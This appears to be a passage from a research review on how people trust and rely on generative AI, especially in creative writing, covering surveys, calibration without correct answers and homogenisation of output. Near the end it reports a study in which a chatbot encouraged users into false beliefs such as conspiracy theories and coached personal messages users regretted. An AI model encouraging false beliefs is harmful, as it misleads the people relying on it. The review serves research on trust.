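When people are asked about "AI", they may think of a chatbot, the companies that make chatbots or the technology's effect on society. AP-NORC (2026) found that daily use of AI chatbots among American adults rose from 6 per cent in 2024 to 11 per cent in 2026. In the 2026 survey, 52 per cent expected AI to do society more harm than good over the next decade, and 14 per cent expected more good than harm. A person can consistently think that AI will put many people out of work and that it gives good advice on spreadsheets.

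People can trust the information AI gives them and still expect AI to harm society. NORC found that 80 per cent of those who used AI daily in their personal lives trusted its information at least somewhat, but 31 per cent thought it would make American society worse over the next 20 years. Gillespie and colleagues found that people were more confident in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security or ethical use, and suggest that this partly explains why use is high even though trust is low.

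People do not always separate their judgement of how a system was made from their judgement of whether its answers are right. One of Lai and colleagues' interviewees distrusted generative AI as a whole because companies had trained it on artists' work without permission. That objection would count as low trust on a questionnaire, although it has no bearing on whether the system's next answer is right.

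This explanation works less well for people discussing particular products. Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?* describes an analysis of more than 230,000 posts from Reddit's AI forums between November 2022 and June 2025. About 31 per cent of the posts expressed trust and 26 per cent distrust. Personal experience was the most common reason for both, and people wrote far more about whether the systems worked than about ethics. Their distrust was mostly of the tools themselves, although people who join AI forums are not typical of the public.

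### How often do people question an answer?

Conversation records can show what distrustful users do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, from November 2026, examines 489,283 chatbot answers together with the user's next message. The conversations come from two collections, one that people had shared publicly and one that people had agreed to give to researchers. A language model sorted the users' messages. Of these, 368,644 responded to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, and in 28.7 per cent of those cases the user asked for support ("Are you sure?") or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on without visible objection.

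Users concentrated their questioning in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users checked or challenged about 71 per cent or more of the replies. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0 per cent) or information (12.4 per cent) than help with writing (5.2 per cent). After one check or challenge, another was 25.5 percentage points more likely at the next opportunity, mainly because some conversations contained more questioning throughout. Users checked and challenged slightly more when the wording expressed uncertainty, and in technical conversations such wording was linked more to checking than to challenging.

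Users who carry on without objecting may still have tested the answer. Suppose a programmer runs every piece of code the chatbot gives her. The analysis counts a challenge when she reports an error and an acceptance when the code works and she asks for the next piece, although she tested the code both times. Chat logs also omit whatever people do outside the conversation. In Stack Overflow's survey, 16 per cent of respondents said they now visited the site more often to check where AI answers came from.

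The analysis leaves out answers that received no reply, so it misses users who got what they needed as well as those who gave up. Asking the chatbot may also be a poor way to check its answers. The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* who asked ChatGPT whether its invented cases were real would count as having checked. Users often had little else to check an answer against, at least in the released records, where 31.9 per cent of answers invoked research, experts or some other authority but only 1.33 per cent contained a written web address.

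### Trust without use

Some people say they trust AI but don't use it. In NORC's survey, 20 per cent of those who never used AI in their personal lives trusted its information some or a lot, or about 8 per cent of all adults. Some of them may use it at work. Others may have no task it would help with, which would not count as disuse.

People may also avoid generative AI for reasons unrelated to trust. Ryser and colleagues report two objections that a more accurate chatbot would not resolve. One respondent would not use ChatGPT for university work because "I want to do my work myself", and a non-user remarked that people are allowed to use their own brains more.

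Quinnipiac University asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Three per cent would rely on the AI alone, 81 per cent wanted both and 14 per cent wanted the human alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, took the wish for a human as a sign of low trust. The 81 per cent may just be prudent, because a less accurate reader can still catch errors that a more accurate one misses. The 14 per cent are closer to disuse, because they would turn down a tool they had been told to assume was more accurate.

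Non-users can also get high trust scores because of how the questions are worded. Lai and colleagues surveyed 934 people in China and found that those with higher trust scores used AI more often, with a standardised coefficient of 0.31 after adjusting for age, education and other differences. But three of the ten statements in their trust scale begin "I would trust generative AI tools more if" and then name an improvement, such as providing sources. Someone who distrusts today's chatbots because they don't provide sources could agree strongly with all three, which would raise her trust score. When the researchers included all three parts of the scale in the same model, people who agreed more with these statements used AI less often and for fewer purposes.

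## What happens to calibration when an output has no correct answer?

Almost every experiment so far used questions with known answers. Many requests to generative AI have no such answer, but Lee and See's account requires one for three separate purposes.

### The three jobs of a correct answer

Correct answers define how reliable a system is, and so the level a user's trust should match. They also supply the feedback that corrects trust, as they did in Jones and colleagues' experiments. And they let researchers classify each act of reliance as right or wrong, which they do when calculating RAIR and RSR.

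Suppose Marta asks a chatbot for ten versions of a short story about the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, which she wants to send to a magazine. The stories can't be marked correct or incorrect, but she could count the ones she would be happy to send. If she would send seven and her brother, who likes comic stories, would send two, the chatbot is 70 per cent reliable for her and 20 per cent reliable for him. Lee and See's definition of trust allows for this, since it refers to an individual's goals. But researchers could no longer measure the chatbot's reliability once and compare everyone's trust with that one figure.

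Marta also gets poor feedback. She knows at once whether she enjoys a story, but not whether it is good. If the magazine rejects it, the editor may have disliked it or may already have two stories about earthquakes. If the magazine accepts it, she still won't know whether a story of her own would have done better.

Sorting her decisions is even harder. If she replaces her own opening paragraph with the chatbot's, RAIR counts the switch only if hers was wrong and the chatbot's was right, but neither word applies to an opening paragraph. Weisz, He and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* about false positives and false negatives, the usual measures of error for systems that classify things. They write that "these metrics have no meaning" in generative uses.

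### Facts, craft and taste

That goes too far for some parts of Marta's story. It is easy to check the story's length and whether a baker tells it. The earthquake struck on the morning of 1 November, so a version that sets it at midnight is wrong. Experienced readers will often agree about matters of craft, such as whether the dialogue sounds like speech. The rest depends on Marta's taste and purpose. She may want a hopeful ending, or a baker who reminds her of her grandfather.

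| | Facts and instructions | Craft | Taste and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can judge | Anyone who counts the words or looks up the date | Experienced readers | The user, sometimes only after reading |
| Reliability | Share of outputs that are right | A ranking, or a pass rate if the judges agree on a pass mark | A different figure for each user and purpose |
| Feedback | From checking | From editors and other readers, often slowly | From the user's own reaction |
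| Over-reliance | Keeping a wrong date | Keeping dialogue that most experts find wooden | Hard to define apart from the user's own verdict |

Lee and See's account still applies fully to facts and instructions. Marta might learn that the chatbot gets the length right nine times in ten but historical details only six times in ten, and so check the details. In Lee and See's terms, her trust would be calibrated and specific. If she trusted the details as much as the length and sent off the text with the midnight earthquake in it, that would be misuse.

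When an output is a matter of taste, the user's own verdict can replace the correct answer, but only for checking a forecast. If Marta expects to like seven stories in ten and does like seven, her expectation is accurate. Her verdict doesn't work as a test of over-reliance, which means accepting an output that is wrong, because she will rarely accept a story she dislikes. She could regret her choice a month later, but then someone has to decide which of her two verdicts counts. Using her verdict also assumes that her standard stays the same while she uses the system, and that it applies only to the story. Evidence from people who make and judge creative work counts against both assumptions.

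Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated how much of people's shared taste anyone can put into words. They collected 317 million real judgements on 2.8 million texts, including votes on short stories, literary awards and decisions to accept scientific papers. They compared three ways of predicting those judgements. One used only checks that a program can run, another added written criteria for a language model to apply, and the third also learned directly from the texts.

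In coding, mathematics, law and journalism, checks and written criteria covered at least 85 per cent of the preference that the fullest model could predict. In creative writing, humour and peer review, they covered 61 to 85 per cent. Readers of fiction therefore seem to share standards that a list of criteria would miss, although votes and follower counts reflect popularity as well as craft. These percentages exclude personal taste, which Spangher and colleagues group with random noise because their models predict only what readers have in common.

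### Can a panel of experts supply the answer?

Psychologists who study creativity might object that experts judge creative work quite consistently. Their usual method is the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile developed. As *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design* describes it, people with experience in a field rate a set of works independently, in random order, and relative to one another, not to a fixed standard. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025) reports that panels average around ten judges and often reach a reliability of 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect. If experts agree that well, their average rating might serve as the correct answer.

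For craft, this is a good reply. But those figures describe the panel's average rating, which is much more consistent than the ratings of any one judge:

panel reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the reliability of a single judge, which is roughly the correlation between two judges' ratings. A panel of ten reaches a reliability of 0.8 when r is only 0.29. It reaches 0.7 when r is 0.19 and 0.9 when r is 0.47.

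Averaging the judges' ratings cancels out whatever the judges do not share. When r is 0.29, about 29 per cent of the variation in one judge's ratings reflects the common standard, and the rest is personal taste or error. The panel's consistency is therefore good evidence that craft exists, but it does little to show whether a particular reader will like a particular story. A magazine could sensibly use a panel to compare two chatbots, but Marta, who is choosing a story to read to her family, is closer to a single judge.

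Some panels agree much less. In *CLIN* (2026), five people rated short Persian literary texts, and the reliability of their average ranged from 0.40 for originality to 0.56 for elaboration. By the same formula, a single rater's reliability was between 0.12 and 0.20. In *Relationships among creativity indices*, five expert judges rated students' haiku with a reliability below 0.20, so the researchers left the ratings out of their analysis.

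Agreement also depends on the question judges are asked. When literary experts assessed very short stories for *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), agreement ranged from 0.87 on one question to 0.16 on another. They agreed most about the two stories by an expert author. In *A scattered CAT*, Cseh and Jeffries (2019) cite several studies in which procedural choices affected the technique's reliability. A published figure of 0.8 for one panel therefore does not guarantee that another panel will provide a usable standard.

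Even a consistent panel gives researchers less information than a correct answer would. Judges who compare ten stories can pick the best one, but the comparison doesn't show whether any of them is good enough. Researchers can use the judges' ratings to test resolution, which here means whether users trust the better of two chatbots more. To test calibration, they need to know how often a chatbot writes a good story, say 70 per cent of the time, so the judges must also agree on a pass mark. The pass mark depends on the story's purpose, since a story good enough for a school newsletter may not be good enough for a magazine.

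### What comic authors delegated, and why they took it back

People who make creative work for an audience have their own purposes, which no panel can decide for them. In *I'm not thinking anymore, just following the path*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) watched 16 digital comic authors draft a comic about school. They used ChatGPT to develop a storyline and design a main character, then used the image generator Midjourney to draw that character. They had 10 to 15 minutes for each step, with more if they asked.

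At each step, half or more of the authors accepted the AI's work whole or with slight changes. Others reworked its suggestions to fit their own ideas, and a few used it only to assess ideas they already had. The researchers then asked how much each author would want to delegate in future. In 58 per cent of the 48 cases (16 authors at three steps each), the author wanted to delegate a different amount than they just had, and in 82 per cent of those cases they wanted to delegate less. In nine cases, an author who had handed over nearly everything wanted to use AI only to assess their own ideas, or not at all.

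The most common reason, with 13 mentions, was the effort of rewriting prompts until the result matched what the author had in mind. Lee and See's model already covers effort. Authors mentioned unoriginal output ten times, mainly because they found storylines and character designs generic. They also mentioned loss of agency ten times. One author said of the process, "It's convenient, but also uncomfortable because I didn't use my creativity at all."

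From these reasons, Kim and colleagues conclude that trust in creative work should concern whether an AI can offer original ideas and reproduce what the author intends, with few prompts. These are properties of the system, so in Lee and See's terms they describe trustworthiness. Originality and fidelity also conflict, because a drawing that exactly matches the picture in an author's head contains nothing new. Authors partly avoided the conflict by wanting originality while they were inventing and fidelity while they were drawing.

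Loss of agency is harder to fit into the account because it is not a fault in the output. The author who felt she had not used her creativity might have felt the same about a brilliant storyline. Turning down good help is disuse if she wants a finished comic. But if she wants to make up a story herself, she is right to delegate less, because the AI cannot do that for her however well it writes.

The study recorded plans for future use, not later behaviour, and the writers worked quickly on a topic they had not chosen. They also used ChatGPT 3.5, so the complaint about generic ideas may apply less to current models. Better models may not remove the complaint about agency, because it does not depend on the model's quality.

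### When a departure from the prompt is an improvement

Fidelity to intention assumes that the author has an intention before seeing the output. In *When Teams Embrace AI* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), 18 students and recent graduates worked in pairs on stage designs inspired by Dylan Thomas's poem "Do Not Go Gentle into That Good Night". Each pair had two hours to work with Midjourney and could also use ChatGPT.

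One pair received an image with a broken moon, which their prompt had not mentioned. They liked how it changed the atmosphere and included the image in their final designs. The same pair wanted an old father standing with his grown son, but Midjourney kept drawing the son as a child. They treated that as a mistake and rewrote the prompt. A researcher who scored outputs by how closely they followed the prompt would count both departures as errors, and would count keeping the moon as over-reliance.

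Participants could also change their minds about the same image. One participant thought a set of pictures clashed with the tone of the poem, until her partner's comments made her reconsider. She said she would probably have dismissed the pictures if she had been working alone. Another pair could not see why an image differed from their idea, then noticed that it suited some lines of the poem and kept it.

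Weisz and colleagues distinguish optimising users, who want an output that meets criteria they already have, from exploring users, who want to discover possibilities. An explorer's standard comes partly from the outputs. She may still reasonably expect, for instance, that one image in twenty will surprise her usefully, and she can be right or wrong about this. But if seeing the images changes what she counts as useful, researchers cannot fix the standard beforehand and test her trust against it. This problem does not arise with a ship's position, since the *Royal Majesty* was 17 miles off course whatever her officers thought.

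A few episodes from student workshops show that a departure from the prompt is not always an error, at least for someone who is exploring. One participant said he would not use generative AI at all if it gave him no additional inspiration. There are too few episodes to show how often people keep unexpected outputs.

### The same work with an AI label

People's judgements of a work also depend on who they think made it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports the largest set of experiments on this. In 16 experiments between March 2023 and June 2024, the researchers gave about 27,000 participants poems or stories to read and varied what they said about the author. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2 per cent when readers learned of AI involvement, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary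 from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross.

Most of the texts came from ChatGPT, but poor writing doesn't explain the result. In an experiment described in the study's *Online Appendix*, 1,572 people read prize-winning stories by human authors. They rated the stories' appeal 0.393 points lower when the researchers attributed the stories to an AI, and 0.390 points lower when the researchers attributed them to a person using an AI.

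The penalty does not appear in every experiment. In an early version of *Art-ificial Intelligence*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) found no meaningful effect for short stories. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* describes tests with identical recordings, in which an AI label lowered liking for classical music but not consistently for electronic music.

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, also found no reliable penalty for an AI label when 254 people read one of two very short stories by the chatbot Claude. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the stories 4.72 on average when they thought a human had written them, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no author named. The first two averages differ by about 4 per cent, but the experiment was too small to distinguish a 6 per cent penalty from none.

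The label did change how long readers thought the story had taken to write, from 148 minutes if they thought the author was human to 6 minutes if they thought it was an AI. People who imagined more effort tended to enjoy the story more. Readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story with an AI label than one with a human label, but enthusiasts showed no such difference.

The newest study, *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 unlabelled pictures was made by a human or an AI. The typical respondent got 60 per cent right. Among those who also named a favourite, 76.6 per cent thought a human had made it, compared with 54.6 per cent of everyone else judging the same pictures. The gap was about as large for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones.

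People may like a picture more because they believe a person made it, or they may assume a person made it because they like it. The picture test cannot separate these explanations, because respondents named their favourite after judging all the pictures. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them, so the link appears in either order. Those readers rated the AI's poems higher on average, but were more likely to attribute a poem to a human when they liked it.

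### Disuse or a preference about authorship?

Whether it is disuse to mark down a story because an AI wrote it depends on what the reader wanted, since disuse means rejecting a system where it would have helped. Someone who reads a memoir to learn how another person lived through a war does not get that from a machine's invention, even if every sentence is the same, so the AI label is relevant to whether the text serves her purpose. Someone who wants a pleasant picture to cover a stain on the wall does not have that reason to care whether an AI made it.

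Preferences about authorship should mainly affect judgements that involve the author, and some evidence fits this. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), labelling a painting as AI-made lowered ratings of its profundity and worth the most and barely changed surface-level judgements. The *Online Appendix* reports that, in every experiment that measured perceived authenticity, it statistically accounted for the penalty. A reader who values a story as one person's testimony could reasonably find it less authentic after learning that nobody lived or imagined it.

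Other results look more like bias. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* describes an experiment in which 119 people rated 28 images with randomly assigned labels. They rated images with an AI label lower on every quality, including how bright and colourful they were, which does not depend on who made them. The drop averaged 0.18 points but was larger for how expensive (0.45) and how skilful (0.30) the images seemed, so a general prejudice and a concern with authorship may both have played a part. Raj and colleagues also told some readers to judge a story's objective quality and coherence and others to judge its artistry, and the penalty was much the same. If readers could set authorship aside, those judging objective quality should have shown a smaller penalty.

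However, most of these experiments measured only ratings, and people who give a text a low rating may still choose to read it. In one experiment, Raj and colleagues let readers give up a 10-cent bonus for another text by the same kind of author, and the label had no detectable effect on whether they did. This is weak evidence that the penalty disappears when people have to choose, because the plain AI label did not significantly lower the story's appeal in that experiment either.

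The penalty also affects whether a writer should use AI. If Marta's magazine tells readers about any use of AI, they may like her story less. Rewriting the chatbot's draft may not help, since readers marked down collaborations as much as AI stories. Writing the story herself could then be the better choice, even if the chatbot writes better prose. This would not be disuse, because the chatbot's text would serve her purpose less well. She could make that choice without thinking her readers are right to care.

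In the picture test, 37 per cent of the people with the lowest opinion of AI art chose as their favourite an AI-made picture that they thought a person had made. If someone thinks AI pictures are ugly, that choice is evidence against the belief, although, as Chen and colleagues note, a person can dislike AI art in general and still love an exception. Someone else may object to AI art because she wants to look at things people have made. She was wrong only about the picture's origin, and could reasonably choose a different favourite after learning the truth.

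## How could misuse and disuse be defined and measured in creative work?

If Marta turns down a chatbot's draft of her earthquake story, she may be right because she wants to write the story herself, or wrong because she underrates what the chatbot can do. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a substitute for a correct answer. They could compare what she expected from the AI with what she thinks she got, or calculate the expected value of each way of working. They could also ask whether she later endorses or regrets her choice, or examine the combined effect of many such choices on the whole body of work.

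### Expected and delivered quality

Kim and colleagues, who watched the comic authors, suggest measuring trust by the gap between how original an author expects an AI's output to be and how original it turns out to be. They suggest doing the same for how closely the output matches the author's intention. Where taste is the standard, the author has to supply both numbers:

gap = rating expected beforehand − rating given afterwards

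Suppose Marta expects the chatbot's next four openings to deserve 8 out of 10, and then gives them 4, 5, 7 and 4. She overestimated them by an average of 3 points, so she trusted the chatbot too much. Her excess trust becomes misuse if it changed what she did, for example if she would have written the openings herself had she expected less than 6. Disuse is the opposite mistake. Suppose her brother expects 3, writes his own opening and never finds out that he would have given the chatbot's version 7. Researchers can detect his mistake only by showing him the chatbot's version.

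Researchers need to measure the gap between what users expect and what they get separately for each thing the AI does, since opposite errors about, say, dialogue and titles would cancel out in an average. Users with accurate expectations can still make poor decisions about when to use the AI. Someone who expects dull stories from a chatbot and gets them has a gap of zero, whether or not she should be using it. Kim and colleagues also classified authors as overtrusting by comparing how they relied on the AI with their own opinion of its responses. By this test, seven of the 16 overtrusted ChatGPT with the storyline. Four of the seven wanted to delegate less in future, but the other three did not, perhaps because they cared more about something else, such as saving time.

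### The expected value of each way of working

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging reliance by whether people achieve what they wanted. Over-reliance would mean relying on the AI and not getting the desired outcome. Under-reliance would mean not relying on the AI and missing a desired outcome that only it would have delivered.

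These definitions count under-reliance only when the AI would have done better, but they count over-reliance even when the person would have done no better without it. If a magazine rejects the story Marta wrote with the chatbot, she has over-relied on it, even if the magazine would have rejected her own story too. A fairer test would compare the results with and without the AI for both errors. It would also use expected results, as Guo and colleagues do for questions with right answers, because a single rejection may be bad luck.

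The numbers in the following example are invented. Marta scores everything on one scale, set so that she would give up one point of quality to save one point of effort.

| Way of working | Quality | Effort | Quality minus effort | Value of authorship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Unedited AI draft | 55 | 5 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| AI draft that she edits | 72 | 20 | 52 | 5 | 57 |

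If Marta just needs a story for a school newsletter, authorship has no value to her, and editing the AI's draft is the best option, at 52 points. Working alone would be disuse and would score 12 points lower. Sending off the unedited draft would score 2 points lower and would be mild misuse, because she would be relying on the chatbot for more than she should.

If she also wants to have written the story herself, the last column applies and working alone scores highest, with 60 points against 57 and 50, so editing the AI's draft is now overuse. The chatbot, its drafts and Marta's skill are the same in both cases, but she neglects the tool in one and overuses it in the other because her goal is different.

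Researchers would only need to know whether full authorship is worth more than 16 points to her. Above that threshold, working alone is best if editing always preserves a quarter of authorship's value, as it does here. They could ask how much extra time she would spend to write the whole story herself and convert the answer into points.

Quality and effort are easier to measure. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) measured quality by readers' ratings and effort by completion time. People wrote very short stories, or hypotheses about puzzles such as why the stars might be disappearing one by one. Text that the AI produced alone got the best ratings and took people the least time. When people and the AI shared the work, the results were better if the AI finished a person's draft than if a person finished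 the AI's draft, but having the AI finish saved almost no time.

If only quality and effort count, everyone in that study should have copied the AI, unlike in the illustration. Some of them had good reason to write for themselves only if another benefit also counts, such as authorship or enjoyment. For people who enjoy writing, the effort itself can be a benefit.

But people can use these extra benefits to justify any choice after the fact. If Marta refused the chatbot out of groundless distrust, she could later say that authorship had been worth 20 points to her. Researchers can limit this by asking her, before she chooses, how much she values each benefit. This helps little when a writer says that no amount of saved time would make up for losing authorship, because the two then can't be measured on one scale.

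### Later endorsement or regret

A writer could also judge some time later whether she was right to use or refuse the AI. Using it would count as misuse if she came to regret it, and refusing it would count as disuse if she came to regret that. This test uses no points or scales, and it lets her consider things she hadn't thought of at the time.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found regret of this kind in conversations with the chatbot Claude. In about 50 cases, people had sent partners, relatives or others messages that the AI had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it at once, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Although these were personal messages rather than stories, their complaint resembles that of the comic author who felt she had not used her creativity.

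In about 50 other cases, people had adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, with the AI's encouragement. Most of them kept those beliefs and expressed no regret. A test based on regret would therefore miss some of the people the AI had misled most badly. Sharma and colleagues could also detect only regret expressed in the same conversation, so they would have missed any that came later.

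After a longer wait, people can misremember which ideas were their own. In an experiment reported in *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and wrote a sentence about each. A chatbot helped with some of the ideas and some of the sentences. A week later, the participants tried to recall where the ideas had come from. They were right about 92 per cent of the time when they had done everything themselves. When the chatbot had helped with the idea and they had written the sentence alone, they were right only 38 per cent of the time, worse than chance, yet their average confidence was 80 out of 100.

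A writer who thinks the AI's idea was hers can't regret using it, so researchers could show her a record of the session before asking whether she does. They should also ask before she hears from the magazine, since a rejection might make her regret a sensible choice. To test for disuse, they could show her what the chatbot would have written. It's still unclear how long they should wait before asking, because she may regret a choice after a week but be glad of it after a year.

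### The effect on the whole body of work

Writers may each be right to use an AI and never regret it, yet together produce a narrower range of stories. Doshi and Hauser (2024) reported early evidence of this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence adventure story for young readers. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories before learning whether AI had been involved.

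Stories by writers who could request five ideas scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness than stories by people working alone. Usefulness here meant suitability for the audience and the prospect of publication. Writers who had done poorly on a test of creativity gained the most, and the most creative gained little or nothing.

But the writers who could get AI ideas also wrote stories that were more like one another. Doshi and Hauser measured this with embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The increase in similarity was about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among the unaided stories.

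Doshi and Hauser compare writers' use of AI to a social dilemma, in which people who each do what is best for themselves leave the group worse off. As an illustration, suppose that each of 100 writers gains 8 points by using an AI, but also makes stories more alike, which takes 0.2 points from every writer, including herself. Using the AI then leaves any writer 7.8 points better off than not using it, whatever the others do. But if all 100 use it, each gains 8 points and loses 20, ending up 12 points worse off than if nobody had.

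Better calibration would not help these writers, because the AI already does what each of them expects. Lee and See define trust in terms of an individual's goals, so their account does not cover harm to everyone else.

Doshi and Hauser did not measure harm to readers, and someone who reads only one of the stories loses nothing if the others resemble it. *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) cites research in which people preferred typical designs at first sight and came to prefer unusual ones only after seeing them repeatedly. Similarity matters more to a magazine editor, who has to fill a year of issues, than to Marta.

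Later work mostly supports the finding that AI text is less varied. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies in which human essays added roughly two to eight times as much diversity to the collection as GPT-4 essays did. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared ten language models with human writers from an online forum and found that the models' stories were more alike. Common remedies, such as increasing the randomness of the output, made little difference. Both results concern text that models wrote alone, so they show the effect of copying an AI but not of building on its ideas.

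When people and AI work together, the results vary more. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), which combined many experiments, found large differences between studies in how much AI increased creativity, and more uniform output only in some settings. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) concludes that varied AI personas can reduce this uniformity. Nguyen and colleagues also found more variety in most of their comparisons when the AI drew on five models and many personas instead of one model.

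Researchers disagree about whether AI makes work more alike when it supplies the ideas or when it does the writing. Boussioux and colleagues describe earlier research as showing that AI help with ideas makes work more alike, whereas AI polishing of human ideas largely does not. Nguyen and colleagues found nearly the opposite. When one AI model supplied the ideas and people did all the writing, the stories were only slightly less varied than unaided ones, and the hypotheses were more varied. When people supplied the ideas and the AI did the writing, variety was lower in both tasks. Measurement may explain part of the disagreement, because embeddings can reflect wording as well as plot, and an AI that writes everyone's final text may give it a similar style. The AI in that setting also did more than polish, since it wrote the whole text.

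The effect also depends on how many people use the AI. Nguyen and colleagues define diversity as the average difference between two pieces picked at random. If a share x of people use the AI, then:

diversity = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M

H is the average difference between two unaided stories, A is the average difference between two AI-assisted stories, and M is the average difference between an unaided story and an AI-assisted one. If H is 0.60, A is 0.40 and M is 0.65, diversity is 0.60 when no one uses the AI, 0.61 when a fifth of writers use it, and 0.40 when everyone does. Diversity rises at first because the AI-assisted stories are unlike the unaided ones, then falls as more writers use the AI and produce stories that resemble each other.

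Several of Nguyen and colleagues' curves for the mixed models peaked at partial use. The researchers simulated the spread of AI by mixing pieces from separate groups, so the curves leave out any tendency of writers to imitate or avoid each other.

By this criterion, misuse occurs when so many people use an AI in the same way that the lost variety outweighs the gains to writers and readers. Disuse occurs when wider use would still add more than it removed. Applying the criterion requires a judgement about how much variety is worth, and the result applies to the group. Marta's use of the chatbot might add variety this year and reduce it next year, even if she does nothing differently. An editor or the designer of a writing tool can act on the result more easily than she can.

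### What can behaviour show?

Without right answers, researchers can't use RAIR or RSR, but they can still record how much of an AI's work a person used. One measure is the share of the AI's text that remains in the final version. Another, which Ibrahim and colleagues recommend, is normalised edit distance. This is usually the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the AI's draft into the final text, divided by the length of the longer of the two texts. It is 0 for an exact copy and close to 1 for a complete rewrite.

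Measures of how closely a person's writing matches an AI's suggestion need a baseline, because two people writing about the same thing will produce similar text anyway. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, 47 people wrote about a short story by O. Henry, with an AI suggestion for one of their two tasks. On a measure of similarity in meaning that runs from −1 to 1, their writing scored 0.68 against the AI's suggestion when they had seen it and 0.64 when they had not. A reader who saw only the first score could easily conclude that they had taken most of their ideas from the AI.

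Overlap in wording can also miss the influence of ideas. In the creative task, the AI's suggestion was a bullet-point outline. Twenty-two of the 23 people who saw it said they had used it, but on three of the four overlap measures their writing was not significantly closer to the outline than that of people who had never seen it. In the analytical task, people saw a complete answer. Fewer said they had used it (15 of 24), but overlap rose significantly on three of the four measures. Judged by overlap alone, people relied on the AI much less in the creative task, which is the opposite of what they reported. Doshi and Hauser's writers could not paste the AI's text, yet their stories were about 5 per cent more similar to its ideas than unaided stories were.

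Counting adopted ideas deals with this problem but requires researchers to decide which ideas people should have rejected. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants listed unusual uses for a paperclip, with suggestions from an AI. Half the suggestions were impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread, and the researchers defined over-reliance as the number of impossible ones a person submitted. However, participants were told they could copy as many suggestions as they liked without penalty, so copying them all may show haste more than trust. The impossible uses also included tightening loose screws, which people sometimes manage to do with a paperclip. Planted errors work better when they are indisputably wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used planted errors in AI-written plans and drafts, and counted a failure to notice one as over-reliance.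 That method can't measure whether a writer relied too much on a plan with no errors and no originality.

The number of alternatives a person requests is harder to interpret, because someone who keeps asking may dislike what she has seen or may be enjoying the search. In Doshi and Hauser's study, writers who could ask for up to five ideas took 2.55 on average, and about a quarter took all five. Among the comic authors, those who handed the most work to the AI sent more prompts on average when designing and drawing a character, but slightly fewer when developing the storyline.

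Researchers can also record which stages a person delegates to AI, such as coming up with ideas, drafting or finishing. This seems the most useful of these measures, because both the sense of authorship and the variety of the results depend on who does each stage. But counting the stages would treat them all as equally important. Seven of the comic authors wanted AI to take over repetitive work such as sketching and colouring. An author who delegates both may have given up less of what she cares about than one who delegates only the plot.

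Heavy editing is especially easy to misread as distrust. Imagine three writers who each change 60 per cent of a chatbot's draft. One thinks the draft is bad, another thinks it is good but wants every sentence to sound like her, and the third would have been happy to publish it but likes rewriting. Their edit distances are the same, although only the first distrusts the chatbot.

Researchers could use further tests to distinguish whether a writer edits AI drafts heavily out of care, enjoyment or distrust. If she edits her own first drafts just as heavily, her editing probably reflects care. If she turns down an offer to have someone else do the editing to the same standard, she probably enjoys it. Distrust becomes the more likely explanation if she edits a draft more when she believes an AI wrote it than when she believes a person did, although she may just want to remove traces of AI that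 her readers would dislike.

### How much should users' own reports count?

Self-report should arguably have a larger role in creative work than in factual tasks. Researchers can assume that the officers of the *Royal Majesty* wanted to know where the ship was, but only Marta can say whether she wants a good story or wants to have written one herself, and whether editing is a chore to her. Researchers need that information to tell which of the two totals in the illustration applies to her.

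*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* lists circumstances in which adopting an AI's text becomes a concern. Asking the writer can help researchers identify some of these, but it isn't always enough. One is that the text misrepresents her views, which researchers can hardly judge without asking her. Another is that using the AI defeats the purpose of the task, and she can state that purpose if it is her own. But the list also includes cases in which the writer doesn't know how much the AI has shaped her text. Her answer can reveal this only if researchers compare it with a record of what she did.

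Asking people how satisfied they are is a weaker method. If Marta rates her trust in the chatbot 9 out of 10 beforehand and its story 9 out of 10 afterwards, her trust may be well calibrated, or her fondness for the chatbot may have raised both ratings, so her satisfaction is not an independent check on her trust. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more approval than usual to conversations with a greater potential to distort their beliefs or actions, so a high rating at the time is not reliable evidence that the AI served them well.

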